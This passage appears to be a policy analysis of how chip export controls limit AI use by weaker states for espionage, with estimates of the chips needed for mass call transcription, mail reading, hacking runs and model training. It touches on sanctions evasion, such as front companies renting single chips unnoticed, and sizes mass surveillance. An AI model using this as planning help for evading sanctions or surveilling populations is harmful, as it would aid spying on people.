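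These changes make little difference to North Korea, Iran and Russia, which sanctions already bar from buying advanced chips. A state such as Mali probably has more trouble paying for chips than getting permission to buy them.

In October 2026, China published its own draft export controls on AI technology. They exempt open-source technology that is already public, so they would not affect models that weaker states have already downloaded. But a government that controls exports could press its companies to stop publishing their best new models. Because the leading open models are Chinese, that would widen the lag for Iran and North Korea more than any American rule has.

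### Smuggled chips and rented computers

The public evidence of smuggling is thin. The American bureau considered the risk serious enough to add five countries to its licence list, and EconoTimes reports that members of Congress are examining whether officials mishandled an investigation in Singapore into diverted chips, a case that involves Nvidia. Both suggest that diversion happens, or that officials believe it does, but neither shows how many chips have reached China, let alone Iran.

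Renting has probably been more important for Chinese companies, because until November it was easy and often legal. According to BIS (2026), the new rule is meant to stop anyone evading existing restrictions by computing remotely in third countries. But it applies only to "significant" amounts, and an intelligence operation may need just one or two chips. A front company working for North Korea breaks American sanctions if it rents a single chip from a small cloud provider, but it will hardly stand out among the provider's other customers.

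Hackers can also steal computing power. Google suspects one China-linked group of doing this, and North Korea's hackers have plenty of experience breaking into companies.

### How much computing each job takes

How much chip export controls matter depends on the amount of work a state wants models to do. A language model can read a mailbox of 50,000 emails with very little computing. At 300 words each, the emails contain 15 million words, or about 20 million tokens. AISI estimated that one of its attack runs with GLM-5.2, which used 100 million tokens, cost about $46. At that rate, reading the mailbox would cost about $9. The true figure is perhaps several times higher, because a model processes the same text repeatedly during an attack run, and suppliers charge less for text it has already processed.

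The attack itself also takes little compute. Assuming a server with eight good chips processes 10,000 tokens a second, it would finish 100 million tokens in under three hours, so a service with one such server could make eight attempts a day.

Listening to a whole country takes far more computing power. Three minutes of speech a day from each of Mali's roughly 25 million SIM cards adds up to 1.25 million hours of audio. If one chip transcribes 100 hours of audio in an hour, the job takes 12,500 chip-hours a day, or about 520 chips running day and night. Actual speeds vary with the model, the chip and the recording quality, so the table also shows results for speeds ten times lower and ten times higher.

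| Daily audio | Chips at 10 hours of audio per chip-hour | At 100 | At 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 officials, 3 hours each (300 hours) | 1 to 2 | Less than 1 | Less than 1 |
| 1 million lines, 3 minutes each (50,000 hours) | 208 | 21 | 2 |
| 25 million lines, 3 minutes each (1.25 million hours) | 5,208 | 521 | 52 |
| 1 billion lines, 3 minutes each (50 million hours) | 208,333 | 20,833 | 2,083 |

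A person or a model must then read the transcripts. People speak about 9,000 words an hour, so 1.25 million hours a day produce roughly 15 billion tokens. Having a model read them would take about 17 of the eight-chip servers, adding some 140 chips to the 520.

Export controls are irrelevant for the officials' phones. One ordinary chip is enough at all but the slowest speed, and a service that has hacked 100 phones can get a second. The controls begin to matter for a city and matter a great deal for a country. Even so, 520 chips fit in 65 servers, which one or two lorries could carry. If chips rent for $2 an hour, which is also an assumption, the transcription costs $25,000 a day, or about $9 million a year, which Iran could pay. It would have more trouble installing and repairing the machines without the maker's help, and keeping a data centre of that size secret.

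Only a major power has both the access to intercept a billion lines and the chips to process them. A weaker state lacks the chips, but it couldn't intercept that many lines anyway.

Training a new model takes even more chips. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, and that the American company xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ to train Grok 4, released in July 2025, though it calls the Grok 4 figure speculative. An H200 does at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40 percent of that. At that rate, training Kimi K2.5 in three months would have taken about 1,900 H200s, and training Grok 4 in the same time about 160,000.

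Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and the American model Grok 4 scored almost the same on Epoch AI's index of general ability, at 148 and 147. If the estimates are roughly right, Moonshot matched Grok 4 six and a half months later with about a ninetieth of the computing. Part of the saving came from better methods that the whole industry learns. Part may have come from distillation, in which case American companies' chips did some of the computing. Export controls can keep 160,000 chips out of China much more easily than they can keep out 1,900.

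### Quality, scale and falling prices

Chip controls limit the scale at which weaker states can use AI, but affect the quality of their models only indirectly. North Korea and Iran could not train a frontier model even if they could buy chips freely, because they lack the engineers, data and money. They use models made elsewhere, mostly in China, so controls on Chinese companies also limit the quality of the models everyone else can download. If the US approves H200 sales to a Chinese laboratory, the hacking tools available to North Korea may improve a few months later.

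Chip export controls do not limit a single targeted operation. An intelligence service that wants to read one minister's mail needs only an open-weight model and a chip or two, and it would hardly do better with 500 chips. Most of the espionage on record from 2025 and 2026 is of this kind. The Russian operation against drone makers, the North Korean phishing and the Iranian naval handbooks could all have been done on modest hardware, with some loss of quality on the hardest tasks.

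Falling prices weaken the limit on scale. AISI compared the costs of pairs of models on hacking problems that both models in the pair solved every time. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 a problem, while GLM-5.2, released four months later, cost $6.12. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, while DeepSeek's V4-Pro, released five months later, cost 28 cents. These figures use the makers' advertised prices, which may not cover their costs, but a fall of more than 97 percent in five months is large enough that the underlying costs probably fell too.

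Suppose a weaker state has 10 chips and a major power has 1,000, and each wants to transcribe the calls of 25 million people. The table shows what happens as better software reduces the number of chips needed.

| Chips needed for the whole job | Share the weaker state can transcribe | Share the major power can transcribe | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 520 | 2 percent | 100 percent | 52 to 1 |
| 52 | 19 percent | 100 percent | 5 to 1 |
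| 5 | 100 percent | 100 percent | 1 to 1 |

AI narrows the gap between intelligence services on tasks that can be finished. Once a service has transcribed every call it has intercepted, more chips add nothing to that task, so a small service can catch up with a large one that finished long ago. The same is true of translation and sorting stolen mail. Cheap AI therefore helps weaker states most with these tasks, and export controls will fail there first.

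Hacking has no such end, because there is always another network to probe and more software to search for flaws. When prices fall tenfold, both states can afford ten times as many attempts, so the major power still makes a hundred times as many as the weaker state. If flaws become harder to find as the easy ones run out, so that discoveries grow with the square root of attempts, the major power finds ten times as many flaws as the weaker state, the same ratio as before prices fell. The price drop also cuts the billion-line job from about 20,800 chips to 2,080, which makes it much easier for the few states that can intercept that many lines.
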